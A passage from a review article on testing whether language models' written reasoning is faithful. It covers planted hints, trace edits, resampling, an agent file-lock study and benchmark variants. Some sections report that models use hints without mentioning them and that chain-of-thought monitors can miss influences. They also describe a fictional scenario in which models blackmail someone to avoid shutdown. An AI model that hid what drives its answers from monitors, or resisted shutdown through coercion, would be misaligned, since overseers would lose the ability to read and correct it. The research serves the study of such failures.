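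Their stronger evidence comes from taking traces that a model had written after seeing the hint, but that did not mention it, and attaching them to the question without the hint. With the professor hint, this raised the probability of the hinted answer for all three small models, so part of the hint's effect passed through the traces. But a rationalization could have the same effect. A model biased towards the professor's answer may write a one-sided argument, which may then push it further towards that answer without showing the reader why the argument was one-sided.

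The main reply to the objection is that the test keeps only cases where the hint appears to have changed the answer. A summary can reasonably leave out minor influences, but leaving out the deciding one will mislead the reader. Someone who read the five correct bakery steps would expect the answer to stay at 13 if the note changed, and would be wrong. Turpin and colleagues similarly hold that a good explanation should help people predict what the model will do with other inputs.

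Both sides can be right, because they are making claims about different things. An omission shows that readers cannot treat a trace's failure to mention an influence as evidence that the influence was absent, but it does not show that the steps in the trace are false or that the model ignored them. Zaman and Srivastava themselves accept the hint rate, which is better called the "verbalization rate", as a useful measure of reporting.

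### When the task requires written reasoning

A model can easily use most planted hints without writing anything down, since it only has to copy a letter. But if a problem takes so many steps that the model cannot solve it without writing out intermediate results, the trace should contain at least some of the real computation. Low rates of reporting simple hints may therefore be weak evidence about traces for harder tasks.

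Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025), in *Unspoken Hints*, provide some support for this. They gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, with hints from a "professor". The hint was either the correct answer or an arithmetic expression that the model had to evaluate to get it. These are the results for correct hints, where the expression has two operations:

| Model | Accuracy: no hint | Accuracy: answer given | Accuracy: expression given | Mentions: answer given | Mentions: expression given |
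|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 68% | 94% | 75% | 0% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 48% | 26% | 4% | 14% |

Gemini's accuracy rose by 26 percentage points when the hint gave it the answer, but none of its traces mentioned the hint. When the hint was an arithmetic expression that it had to work out, most of its traces mentioned it. GPT-4o mentioned the expression much less often. Its accuracy rose only slightly, so it may have mostly ignored the expression. These mention rates cover all valid responses, not just those in which the answer changed.

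A model may also have more to write about when a hint conflicts with its own work. Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but reported fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The helpful hints still affected its behaviour by making it recheck its answers significantly less often. Tests that use only wrong hints may therefore overestimate how often a model reports correct ones.

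Even a trace that the model needs can leave out what a monitor is looking for. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports failures on traces that the model demonstrably needed to reach its answer, so rationalizing an answer it already had cannot explain them. A task may require the model to write out some calculations but not everything that influences it. In the bakery problem, for example, the model might have to write down 96 and 26, but it could still use the answer key to decide whether to check its work, without mentioning the key.

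## Editing the trace to see what the answer depends on

Planting a hint tests whether a trace mentions an influence, but not whether the model used the steps it wrote. Trace interventions test that by editing the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues used the first four edits below in 2023. Later studies also swap whole traces and resample single steps.

| Edit | What the experimenter does | Usual measure |
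|---|---|---|
| Cutting short | Keeps the first part of the trace and asks for the answer at once | Share of answers that match the full-trace answer, at each cut |
| Inserting a mistake | Falsifies one step and lets the model continue | Share of answers that change, or accuracy relative to the intact trace |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the trace but keeps its content | Change in accuracy |
| Filler | Replaces the trace with dots | Change in accuracy, or share of answers that change |
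| Swapping | Inserts a trace written for another problem or history | Share of answers or actions that follow the inserted trace |
| Resampling | Removes one step and has the model rewrite the rest many times | Change in the distribution of answers |

### The curve of answer agreement

Lanham and colleagues tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tasks. They sampled 100 traces per question, cut each one after every sentence and asked for the answer. For each share s of the trace kept, the agreement m(s) is the fraction of answers that match the one given after the whole trace. If the model always settles on its answer before it writes anything, the curve is flat at 100%. The area over the curve,

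AOC = 1 − ∫₀¹ m(s) ds,

is larger when the answer settles later.

Suppose the bakery problem is multiple choice, and agreement is 20%, 20%, 30%, 60%, 90% and 100% after zero to five steps. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 0.52 under the curve, so the AOC is 0.48.

To insert mistakes, the team had another model falsify one sentence of the trace, and the original model then continued from that sentence. One problem said that 30% of people own a TV and that 24% of those own at least four. The falsified trace used 20% instead of 24%, and the model calculated 6%. Since 6% was not an answer option, the model chose 4.67%. At least 80% of the inserted mistakes were plausible, but some of the rest may not have been real errors. In those cases, an unchanged answer is weak evidence that the model ignored the trace.

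| Task | AOC, cutting short | AOC, mistakes | Accuracy gain from the trace (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

An answer can depend on a trace that does not improve it. On HellaSwag, the traces changed some answers and lowered accuracy overall. In *See2Think*, Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026) found something similar for models that can mark up an image as they reason. Misleading markings lowered average accuracy on questions about 3D scenes from 64% to 50%, but models that reasoned only in text already scored 63%.

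The AOC also depends on how hard the task is for the model. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often after reasoning than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues describe the larger model's reasoning as less faithful, but that model could probably answer more of the questions without a trace. A fair comparison between models needs tasks that are about equally hard for each.

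The other two edits test whether the trace helps in ways that its stated reasoning does not show. Replacing the trace with dots did not raise accuracy above answering directly, so the extra computation alone did not explain the benefit of reasoning. Rewording the trace hardly changed accuracy, which makes it unlikely that the wording carried hidden information. Zaman and Srivastava apply the filler test to individual answers. They class a trace as unfaithful if the answer stays the same when "..." replaces the whole trace. They use a single "..." because long repeated strings give less reliable results.

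A curve averaged over many traces can rise smoothly even if the answer in each trace settles suddenly. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracks the answer's probability after every step in several families of reasoning models. The probability typically jumped to a stable, high value, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ended. Stopping at that point shortened traces by up to 55% with a negligible loss of accuracy. The paper calls the later steps "epiphenomenal", meaning they have no effect on the answer. However, a later step that checks the answer and finds no error also leaves it unchanged, even though that step might have changed the answer if there had been an error.

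### Two readings of an answer that survives

If step 4 of the bakery trace reads 96 − 70 = 36 and the model still answers 13, it may have ignored the trace or corrected the mistake. The text that it writes after the edit can often show which:

| Continuation | Answer | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| "36 ÷ 2 = 18 bags" | 18 | The model used the written number |
| "Wait, 96 − 70 is 26, so 13 bags" | 13 | It read the step and corrected it |
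| "26 rolls make 13 bags" | 13 | It repaired the step silently, or never used it |
| "36 rolls at two to a bag make 13 bags" | 13 | The answer did not come from the written number |
| "So it fills 15 bags" | 15 | The edit disrupted the model |

Two more runs help explain the silent case. If the model also answers 13 with no trace, it does not need the written steps for this problem. If it answers 18 when forced to answer straight after the edit, but 13 when free to continue, the model repaired the error in the continuation. The experimenter should also rerun the intact trace, because some answers change between runs without any edit.

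### Five corruptions and 13 models

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the intact or corrupted opening lines of solutions to grade-school math problems and had them finish the solutions. They used 100 problems for each kind of corruption. They measured robustness as accuracy after the corrupted lines divided by accuracy after the intact ones.

| Corruption | Average accuracy, intact | Average accuracy, corrupted | Robustness, Ministral 3B | Robustness, GPT-5.2 |
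|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic error | 96.4% | 78.4% | 0.28 | 0.93 |
| Changed unit | 94.8% | 86.2% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| False claim credited to the problem's author | 96.4% | 93.5% | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Skipped steps | 95.2% | 93.0% | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Irrelevant extra steps | 97.8% | 97.4% | 0.94 | 1.00 |

In the published examples, GPT-4o-mini was given the incorrect line 42 + 14 = 54 and carried the error through to the answer. Gemini 3 Flash called a wrong figure a typo and replaced it. Mistral Large wrote that it would review the partial solution, then used the right figure without identifying the wrong one. The robustness ratio scores the last two cases the same, and it would also give full marks to a model that ignored the supplied lines and solved the problem from scratch.

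Some of the corruptions are weaker tests than their names suggest. One changed 240 minutes to 14,400 seconds, which is still correct, and many of the questions don't specify a unit, so Aravindan and Kejriwal advise caution with these results. In their example of irrelevant steps, the added text mentions the answer, 19, three times.

### Recovery and its cost

Those solutions came from a dataset, but von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, edited each model's own traces. They used nine open reasoning models and problems that all nine had solved, including 600 from mathematics competitions. They applied seven edits at five points in each trace and sampled eight continuations per edit. They counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations were correct.

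Most models recovered from the edits almost every time. Early edits did more damage than late ones, and the smallest model recovered least often. Recovery depended more on which model continued the trace than on which model began it. QwQ-32B recovered on 97.1% of problems when it continued edited traces from the smallest model, while the smallest model recovered on 67.1% when it continued edited traces from QwQ-32B.

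To see whether the models detected the edits, the team classified each of the 20 sentences after an edit as expressing doubt or not. In unedited traces, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt. The share rose sharply after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences, so the models were responding to the altered text. Doubt was only slightly more common in traces that reached the right answer, which is weak evidence that doubt caused the models to recover from the edits. Adding "Wait" after the edit tests this more directly. On logic problems, it raised robustness by 20.5 percentage points when the edit was an early switch to an unrelated topic, but by at most 3.2 points after the other early edits.

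Paraphrasing reduced accuracy more consistently than any other edit, unlike in the 2023 experiment. The traces in that experiment averaged four sentences, whereas reasoning models write long traces full of remarks such as "let me check". Paraphrasing removed many of these remarks, and the share of sentences expressing doubt in the continuation fell to 7.6%. A drop in accuracy after paraphrasing is therefore poor evidence that the wording contains hidden information, because the edit also changes how carefully the model continues.

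Recovery can take many extra tokens. The table gives the change in trace length for each edit, calculated from the results for the nine models:

| Edit | Median model | Mean of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step by another model | +6% | +50% |
| Paraphrase | −37% | +28% |
| Random characters | +18% | +86% |
| Unrelated encyclopedia text | +158% | +229% |
| Wrong step | +16% | +58% |
| False mathematical fact | +20% | +64% |
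| Opening of an unrelated trace | +35% | +96% |

The means are misleading because the traces of one model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, grew by about 400% even after a correct step. A typical model's trace grows only a little when it recovers from a wrong step, but much more after unrelated text.

### Effects across languages

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, edited traces for grade-school mathematics problems in 11 languages. They made each model reason in the language of the question, then either removed the last third of the trace or changed a number in its last sentence. When they changed a number, they reported a matching ratio, the share of answers equal to the planted number. A matching answer is better evidence that the model used the trace than an answer that only changed, since disruption alone would rarely produce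 that exact number.

For a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the matching ratio was 0.12 in English and 0.40 to 0.61 in the other ten languages. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models rely more on their traces outside English. But the model may be better at catching errors in English, which would also lower the English ratio.

Qwen3-32B almost never repeated the planted number. The answer may appear more than once in the last third of the trace, so changing one number leaves the others in place. This is likelier than the team's suspicion that the model had seen the problems in training, because a model that had memorized the answers should not have lost 76 percentage points of accuracy in English when the last third was removed.

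Small drops in accuracy also need careful interpretation. A planted error lowered one small model's accuracy in Swahili by only three points, but this was 58% of its original accuracy.

Swapping traces between languages greatly changed accuracy. A 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Chinese questions fell to 40% with Telugu traces, while its accuracy on Telugu questions rose to 87% with Chinese traces.

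### From the thinking draft to the answer

Reasoning models usually write a long thinking draft, then a visible response that may explain the answer again. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested both stages on six open models.

They inserted a false restatement of the answer options into the draft, for example by moving each option to the next letter. An LLM judge then classified whether the continuation corrected the false step or followed it. A draft scored 1, meaning faithful, if it corrected the step and kept its original conclusion, or if it followed the step and changed its conclusion to match. It scored 0 if, for example, it accepted the new letters but still concluded with the old one. An unchanged answer alone would not show whether the model had corrected the false step or accepted it without using it.

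On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the models' average scores ranged from 46% to 58%. QwQ-32B scored 40% when the relabelling was worded to look like an ordinary next step and 69% when it was worded to look like a second check of the options.

In the second stage, the team changed the draft's conclusion. Draft reliance is the share of cases where the model gives the same answer with and without a visible explanation. Draft-answer consistency is the share of answers that match the planted conclusion. R1-32B is a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, and OR1 is the same model after further reinforcement learning.

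| Model | Reliance, GPQA | Consistency, GPQA | Reliance, MMLU facts | Consistency, MMLU facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-32B | 67.1% | 40.8% | 94.5% | 81.8% |
| OR1 | 66.8% | 29.9% | 78.1% | 49.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 83.8% | 19.5% | 85.6% | 13.4% |

The name "draft reliance" overstates what the metric measures. On GPQA, QwQ-32B had the highest draft-reliance score and the lowest consistency, and a model that ignored its draft both times would score perfectly on reliance.

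Low consistency is ambiguous as well. One of the two edits only added an unsupported claim that a different option was correct. A model that followed the pages of argument above that claim was still using its draft. Xiong and colleagues accept that overriding a bad conclusion can improve accuracy, but they count it as unfaithful because a monitor reading the draft would predict the wrong answer.

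### Testing one step at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted single sentences from traces by 16 models. Necessity (N) is how often the answer changes when one sentence is removed, and sufficiency (S) is how often one sentence alone recovers the answer. Their combined score is N × (1 − S). On grade-school mathematics, o4-mini scored 0.875 × (1 − 0.017) = 0.86, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.088 × (1 − 0.803) = 0.02. They conclude that o4-mini's reasoning is genuine and that most of the other models write decorative steps.

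That conclusion is too strong, because necessity is low whenever a trace repeats itself. If step 2 of the bakery trace is missing, the model can still read the 96 in step 4. Each sentence may be dispensable even if the model could not answer without the whole trace. Sufficiency has a related problem, since a line that states the answer is sufficient by itself. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) deals with this by testing each step alone and removing such shortcuts before it tests groups of steps.

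Some of o4-mini's figures also seem to reflect failures to answer. On film reviews, where the only answers are "positive" and "negative", its necessity was 88% and its sufficiency 1.6%. A model that guessed would match its original answer about half the time. It seems likely that many replies contained no readable answer and that the test counted them as changes. The same doubt applies to Kimi-K2.5, which scored between 0% and 3% on this task without written reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty tried three prompt formats and concluded that the model could not classify reviews without reasoning, but a model that was only guessing should score near 50%.

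### Edits that the model would not have written

A planted sentence may have little effect because it reads like someone else's work. Resampling avoids this by letting the model write the replacement. The experimenter keeps the trace up to a chosen sentence and has the model continue from there many times. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, define the importance of sentence Sᵢ as

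importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[p(A′) ‖ p(A)],

where p(A) is the distribution of outcomes with the sentence in place, and p(A′) is the distribution when the model writes something with a different meaning there. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two are identical. Suppose 80% of continuations answer 13 and 20% answer 15 with the sentence, and the split is 50–50 without it. The importance is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22.

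*Thought Anchors* (2025) uses resampling and finds that sentences that state plans or express uncertainty affect the answer more than those that calculate or recall facts. This may be because a model can usually redo a missing calculation.

Macar and colleagues resample repeatedly until an idea stops reappearing later in the trace, and count how many rounds this takes. They then measure the idea's importance using only the continuations that don't contain it. In a fictional scenario where four models could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four rounds, and removing them hardly changed the outcome. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. Someone who only read the traces could easily have taken self-preservation for the motive.

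The team also compared planted and resampled sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other options. The planted sentences, which were handwritten or taken from another model or context, had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail. Resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Of the resampled sentences, 11% had no visible effect on the text around the edit, compared with 24% to 28% of planted ones. The unfamiliar style of planted sentences may explain only part of the gap, because a resampled sentence can also fit the details of the situation better.

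Testing sentences one at a time can miss an influence spread across the trace. In another experiment, the team took 40 traces that were written with a hint in the prompt but did not mention it, and moved growing portions of them to prompts without the hint. The hinted answer usually became gradually more common as the portion grew, with no jump at any one sentence.

Resampling takes a lot of compute, at 100 continuations per sentence in the blackmail experiments. It also cannot easily test a sentence that the model almost never writes. If the model writes 96 − 70 = 26 in 999 of 1,000 attempts, an experimenter who wants to see what follows from 36 has to plant it in the trace. Planting text is also the right way to test what happens when a faulty tool or an attacker adds a false line. But if a planted sentence has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the model ignores sentences it wrote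 itself.

### The file-lock study

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Pedram Mouseli and Massieh Moayedi applied several of these edits to an agent whose actions a program can check. The agent manages three log files and a report, each either locked or unlocked. It must move every unlocked log to an archive, never touch a locked file and leave the report locked. The first observation lists each file's lock setting. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job reverses the lock on a random file and announces which file but not its new setting. The agent can always work out the current settings because the full record of observations and commands stays in its prompt.

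The violation rate is the number of attempts to move or delete a locked file, divided by all attempts that would have succeeded if the file were unlocked. When Qwen3-8B reasoned before each command, its rate was 1.4% to 2.3%, depending on how much earlier reasoning stayed in the prompt. When it gave commands directly, the rate was 22.8%. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate was 3.4% to 4.8% with reasoning and 15.2% without.

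Nearly all the benefit came from reasoning again at each turn. For Qwen3-8B, this lowered the rate by 20.9 percentage points even when the prompt contained no earlier reasoning. Keeping the earlier reasoning lowered it by another 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. In episodes twice as long, keeping the earlier reasoning helped more, reducing the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

Old notes are less useful because they go out of date. The researchers chose 75 moments per model at which a note correctly described a file as unlocked, then announced that its lock status had been reversed. Without new reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 of the 75 cases with the notes and 10 without them. With new reasoning and the notes, it moved the file in 21 cases. Numbering the announcements helped the model tell them apart, and unsafe moves fell from 26 to 13 in a rerun.

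Next, the researchers took 400 saved prompts per model and varied the text just before the command. The table gives violations out of attempts:

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| Dots, as long as the model's reasoning | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
| Reasoning from another episode | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
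| A correct table of the locks | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

The correct table lowered the violation rate per attempt, but Qwen3-8B made so many more attempts that its violations rose from 21 to 32. Evaluators should therefore report violations per decision as well as per attempt. The result also suggests that the reasoning did more than track the locks, since the models often chose a forbidden move even when given the correct settings.

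The swap experiment used pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs. When given the reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 of them, even though the file was locked in its history. Qwen3.5-9B did the same in 41 of 104 pairs. Changing the history while keeping the reasoning fixed altered the decision in at most two pairs.

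These agents acted on the swapped reasoning even though they had the evidence to reject it, which is strong evidence that the written reasoning influenced the action. The effect varied between models when the lock had been reversed once since the start. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs under the swapped reasoning, compared with 4 under its own. For Qwen3.5-9B, the swap made little difference (12 of 303 pairs, compared with 7). Both models are small and come from the same developer, and the task is simple.

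The size of the edit also mattered. When the researchers changed only the sentences that stated the lock's setting, the decision changed in just one pair. The agents seem to have followed the trace's plan and conclusion more than its individual facts. Testing only the small edit would have led the researchers to conclude, wrongly, that the agents ignored their reasoning.

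## Changing the problem to test robustness

Testing a model on altered versions of a problem helps to tell whether it worked out its answer or remembered it from training. The model writes all of its own reasoning in these tests, unlike in tests that plant an error in a reasoning trace.

### What each kind of change can show

| Change | Bakery example | Correct response | What a failure may indicate |
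|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | A potter fires 12 trays of 8 mugs | 13 | Dependence on familiar wording |
| Rewording, reordering, reformatting | The sales figure comes first | 13 | Dependence on wording or layout |
| Irrelevant fact | The bakery opened 30 years ago | 13 | Distraction |
| New numbers | It sells 72 rolls | 12 | A memorized answer, or an arithmetic error |
| Extra step | It sells 10 more rolls in the afternoon | 8 | Difficulty with longer problems |
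| Different method | It packs the rest four to a bag | 6 | A familiar method applied where it does not fit |
| Missing fact | The problem omits the sales figure | "Cannot be determined" | A habit of always giving an answer |

Changing a problem's names or wording, or adding irrelevant facts, doesn't change its answer, so a model that has memorized the answer can still pass. Changing the numbers rules out a memorized answer, but a model that passes may still have memorized the method.

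Changing the problem so that the bakery packs four rolls to a bag tests whether the model is relying on a memorized method. The problem looks almost the same, but 26 ÷ 4 is 6.5, so the model has to notice that the bakery fills only six bags. Variants like this are often harder than the original, so a model may fail them even if it isn't relying on a memorized method.

### Building variants with a known answer

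The answer to the bakery problem is (t × r − s) / b, where t is the number of trays, r the rolls per tray, s the rolls sold and b the rolls per bag. An evaluator can use this formula as a template:

1. Write a program that calculates the answer, and check that it returns 13 for the original values.
2. Give each variable a range that includes its original value and keeps the numbers about the same size. Add conditions that keep the problem solvable: s must be less than t × r, and b must divide the remaining rolls exactly.
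3. Draw values and fill in the text. With t = 11, r = 9, s = 71 and b = 4, the bakery has 28 rolls left and fills 7 bags.
4. Check the answers with a second program written independently, or have a person solve a sample.
5. Read a sample for nonsense, such as a home baker who fills 4,000 trays.
6. After testing the models, reread every variant that nearly all of them got wrong, because the variant may be at fault.

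Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took similar precautions in *GSM-Symbolic*. They read ten variants from each template and reviewed any question that fewer than two models answered correctly.

Even a carefully written program can give wrong answers for some values. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) includes a template for an olympiad geometry problem in which the answer is m + n, where m/n is a length in lowest terms. The template's program searches for the fraction by trying denominators up to 999. A triangle with BC = 101, CA = 120 and AB = 40 meets the stated constraints, but the exact length has a denominator of 448,709, so the program would return the wrong answer. The organizers may screen out such cases. Calculating with exact fractions would prevent the error.

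Changes to the wording need different checks. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, used only changes that a script could reverse, and confirmed that the script recovered the original problem. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, had a language model write the changes. Automatic checks then tested whether each changed problem kept the original numbers, and LLM judges assessed whether it kept the original meaning. Of 5,673 candidates, 4,473 (79%) passed.

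Added sentences are the hardest changes to verify. If a variant adds "The bakery also bakes 30 loaves," a careful reader could wonder whether the loaves go into bags too, even though the sentence may look irrelevant. The safest check is to have several people solve the variant and keep it only if they all give the original answer.

### A paired comparison

Suppose a model answers 180 of 200 problems correctly, and then 168 of 200 variants, one for each problem:

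| | Variant correct | Variant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original correct | 160 | 20 |
| Original wrong | 8 | 12 |

Accuracy fell by six percentage points, from 90% to 84%. The model lost 20 problems and gained 8. If the change had no overall effect, each of these 28 problems would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. The exact form of McNemar's test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8:

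p = 2 × Σₖ₌₀⁸ C(28, k) / 2²⁸ ≈ 0.036.

This is moderate evidence of a real drop. Its size is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 11 points.

An unpaired test would give a p-value of about 0.07 and an interval that includes zero, because some problems are much harder than others and the test treats that variation as noise. A paired test compares each problem with its own variant, so most of the variation cancels out.

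The two accuracy figures alone are not enough to run the paired test. If the model had lost 12 problems and gained none, the drop would still be six points, but p would be 0.0005. With 32 lost and 20 gained, the drop would be the same, but p would be about 0.13. Evaluators should therefore publish the counts of losses and gains.

Running the original problems twice shows how many of the 28 changes to expect from chance alone. The evaluator should also test variants of every problem, including those the model got wrong. A model with an 80% chance of solving each problem would solve about 80% of the variants if changing the problems had no effect. But if the evaluator kept only the problems the model solved the first time, the model's score would appear to drop from 100% to 80%.

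### GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems, and generated 50 variants of each to make 50 test sets of 100 questions. They tested 25 models, first showing each one eight worked examples.

Accuracy varied from one set of variants to another. Phi-3.5-mini scored about 15 points higher on its best set than on its worst. Most models also did better on the original questions than on a typical set of variants. Changing the names in a question affected accuracy less than changing the numbers.

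The team also made problems longer by adding clauses, and accuracy fell with each one. In one problem, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. In a longer version, the price drops to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the total is $24. The longest version adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, which brings the total to $18.

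Some decline in accuracy is natural, because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that accuracy fell faster than the number of steps grew, which fits pattern-matching better than formal reasoning. But they note that a clause may add more than one step, so the comparison is rough.

Adding irrelevant facts to the problems reduced accuracy the most, by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. The paper concluded that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

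### How much of the drop was real

In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov argued that the variation between sets was unsurprising. If a model has a probability p of answering each of N questions correctly, the standard deviation of its score is √(Np(1 − p)). For a model with 82% accuracy on 100 questions, that is 3.8 points. Its best and worst scores on 50 such sets would typically differ by about 17 points, slightly more than the 15-point gap for Phi-3.5-mini.

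The drop from the original questions is harder to dismiss. Phi-3.5-mini scored 88.0% on the originals and 82.1% on the variants. With only 100 original questions, the 95% interval for the original score is about 80% to 93%, which includes the variant score. But this comparison ignores the pairing between originals and variants, so it could miss a real drop.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models and did account for the pairing. Their statistical model was

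log odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁V + uⱼ,

where V is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original question, and uⱼ allows each template j to have its own difficulty. Treating all 5,000 variants as independent would overstate the evidence, because they come from only 100 templates.

The difference between originals and variants was statistically significant for eight of the 20 models, including Phi-3.5-mini, even though its drop could be noise based on the simple interval. With a 5% threshold, about one result in 20 would be significant by chance alone, so at least some of the drops were probably real. A drop is still possible for the other 12 models.

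Harder arithmetic explains part of the effect. Długosz and colleagues found that the numbers in the variants were systematically larger than in the original problems, although Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that they had kept them in a similar range. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' example template, a child originally had 62 toys, while the variants allow 100 to 500. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models made addition errors and applied those rates to this template. For Phi-3.5-mini, the larger numbers lowered the predicted chance of getting all the sums right from 86.6% to 82.1%. This 4.5-point loss is most of the 5.9-point drop the model showed on the full test. For Llama 3 8B, the predicted loss was only 0.8 points.

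The prediction for Phi-3.5-mini probably overstates how often arithmetic causes errors. If arithmetic alone caused errors in 13% of typical questions, the model could hardly have scored 88% on the original questions.

Długosz and colleagues tested the same explanation across all the templates by adding a measure of number size to their statistical model:

γ = Σ log₁₀ n,

where the sum covers the whole numbers written as digits in the question. For the bakery problem, γ = log₁₀(12 × 8 × 70), or about 3.8. An extra digit on any number adds about 1. After this adjustment, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models. Number size also stopped having a significant effect when models wrote a short program and let the computer do the arithmetic.

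Whether an arithmetic slip counts as a failure of reasoning depends on the purpose of the test. A user who needs to know the number of bags gets a wrong answer either way. But a slip after the numbers are made larger is not evidence that the model had memorized the original problem.

Neither objection explains the much larger drops from irrelevant facts. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) examined these drops with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Because the original dataset was not public, Opus generated new distracting clauses for 945 questions. The new clauses caused drops about as large as those in the 2024 study, where GPT-4o's accuracy had fallen from 94.9% to 63.0%.

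GPT-5.5 then reviewed the clauses and judged only 117 (12%) truly irrelevant. In one rejected clause, a review had reclassified three of a basketball player's three-point baskets as two-pointers, which could change his total. On the 117 remaining questions, accuracy fell by no more than two percentage points, and no drop was distinguishable from zero.

This is good evidence that badly checked variants can produce a large false drop, but it does not prove that the 2024 drops were false. A clause that confuses one language model may also confuse the model reviewing it, so the review may have removed fair but difficult distractors. A second reviewer, Opus, kept 36% of the clauses, and its agreement with the first was low (kappa 0.32). Testing the clauses on people could settle the question, and most people would probably still count Oliver's small kiwis.

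### GSM-Plus and MATH-Perturb

GSM-Plus, which Li and colleagues released in 2024, covers a wider range of changes to GSM8K questions. Paul, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *GSM-Plus-BN*, describe its eight types:

- replacing numbers
- using numbers with more digits
- converting between whole numbers, decimals and fractions
- adding an operation
- reversing the problem, so that a known quantity becomes the unknown
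- rewording
- inserting a distracting sentence
- removing a necessary fact

Reversing the bakery problem would mean giving the 13 bags and asking for the number of trays. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered about 61% of the altered questions correctly, well below its score on the originals. Results for each of the eight types are more useful than the overall average, which is hard to interpret because it combines longer problems, harder arithmetic and questions with no answer.

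Paul and colleagues translated the benchmark into Bangla and tested six open models. GPT-OSS-20B had the highest accuracy on the original questions, at 96%, but Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS-120B were more robust to changes in the questions. Accuracy on the original questions therefore did not reliably predict robustness.

MATH-Perturb, which Huang and colleagues released in 2025, makes small edits to competition problems. In its simple version, the edits change the answer, but the original method still works. In its hard version, the problem looks similar but needs a different method.

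Recent results show why the simple and hard versions need separate scores. *Seirênes* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 93.9% on the simple version and 73.9% on the hard one. The first score shows that the model did not depend on the exact original problems. The model could have scored 20 points lower on the hard version because it applied the old method by habit or because the new problems are more difficult. Reading its wrong solutions would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that relies on habit should write out the old method.

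### Where current models stand

The strongest models now handle most changes in wording and layout well, at least in mathematics. They still have trouble with misleading context, conflicting instructions and unanswerable questions. The evidence comes from models released by early 2026, so newer ones may do better.

Golikov and colleagues tested unusual layouts by making 13 changes to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. Some changes were mild, such as inserting "not not" before an adjective. Others reversed the letters of each word or wrote the text up and down the columns of a grid. The prompt explained every change except the "not not" one.

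| Model | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% |
| Nemotron-7B | 53% |

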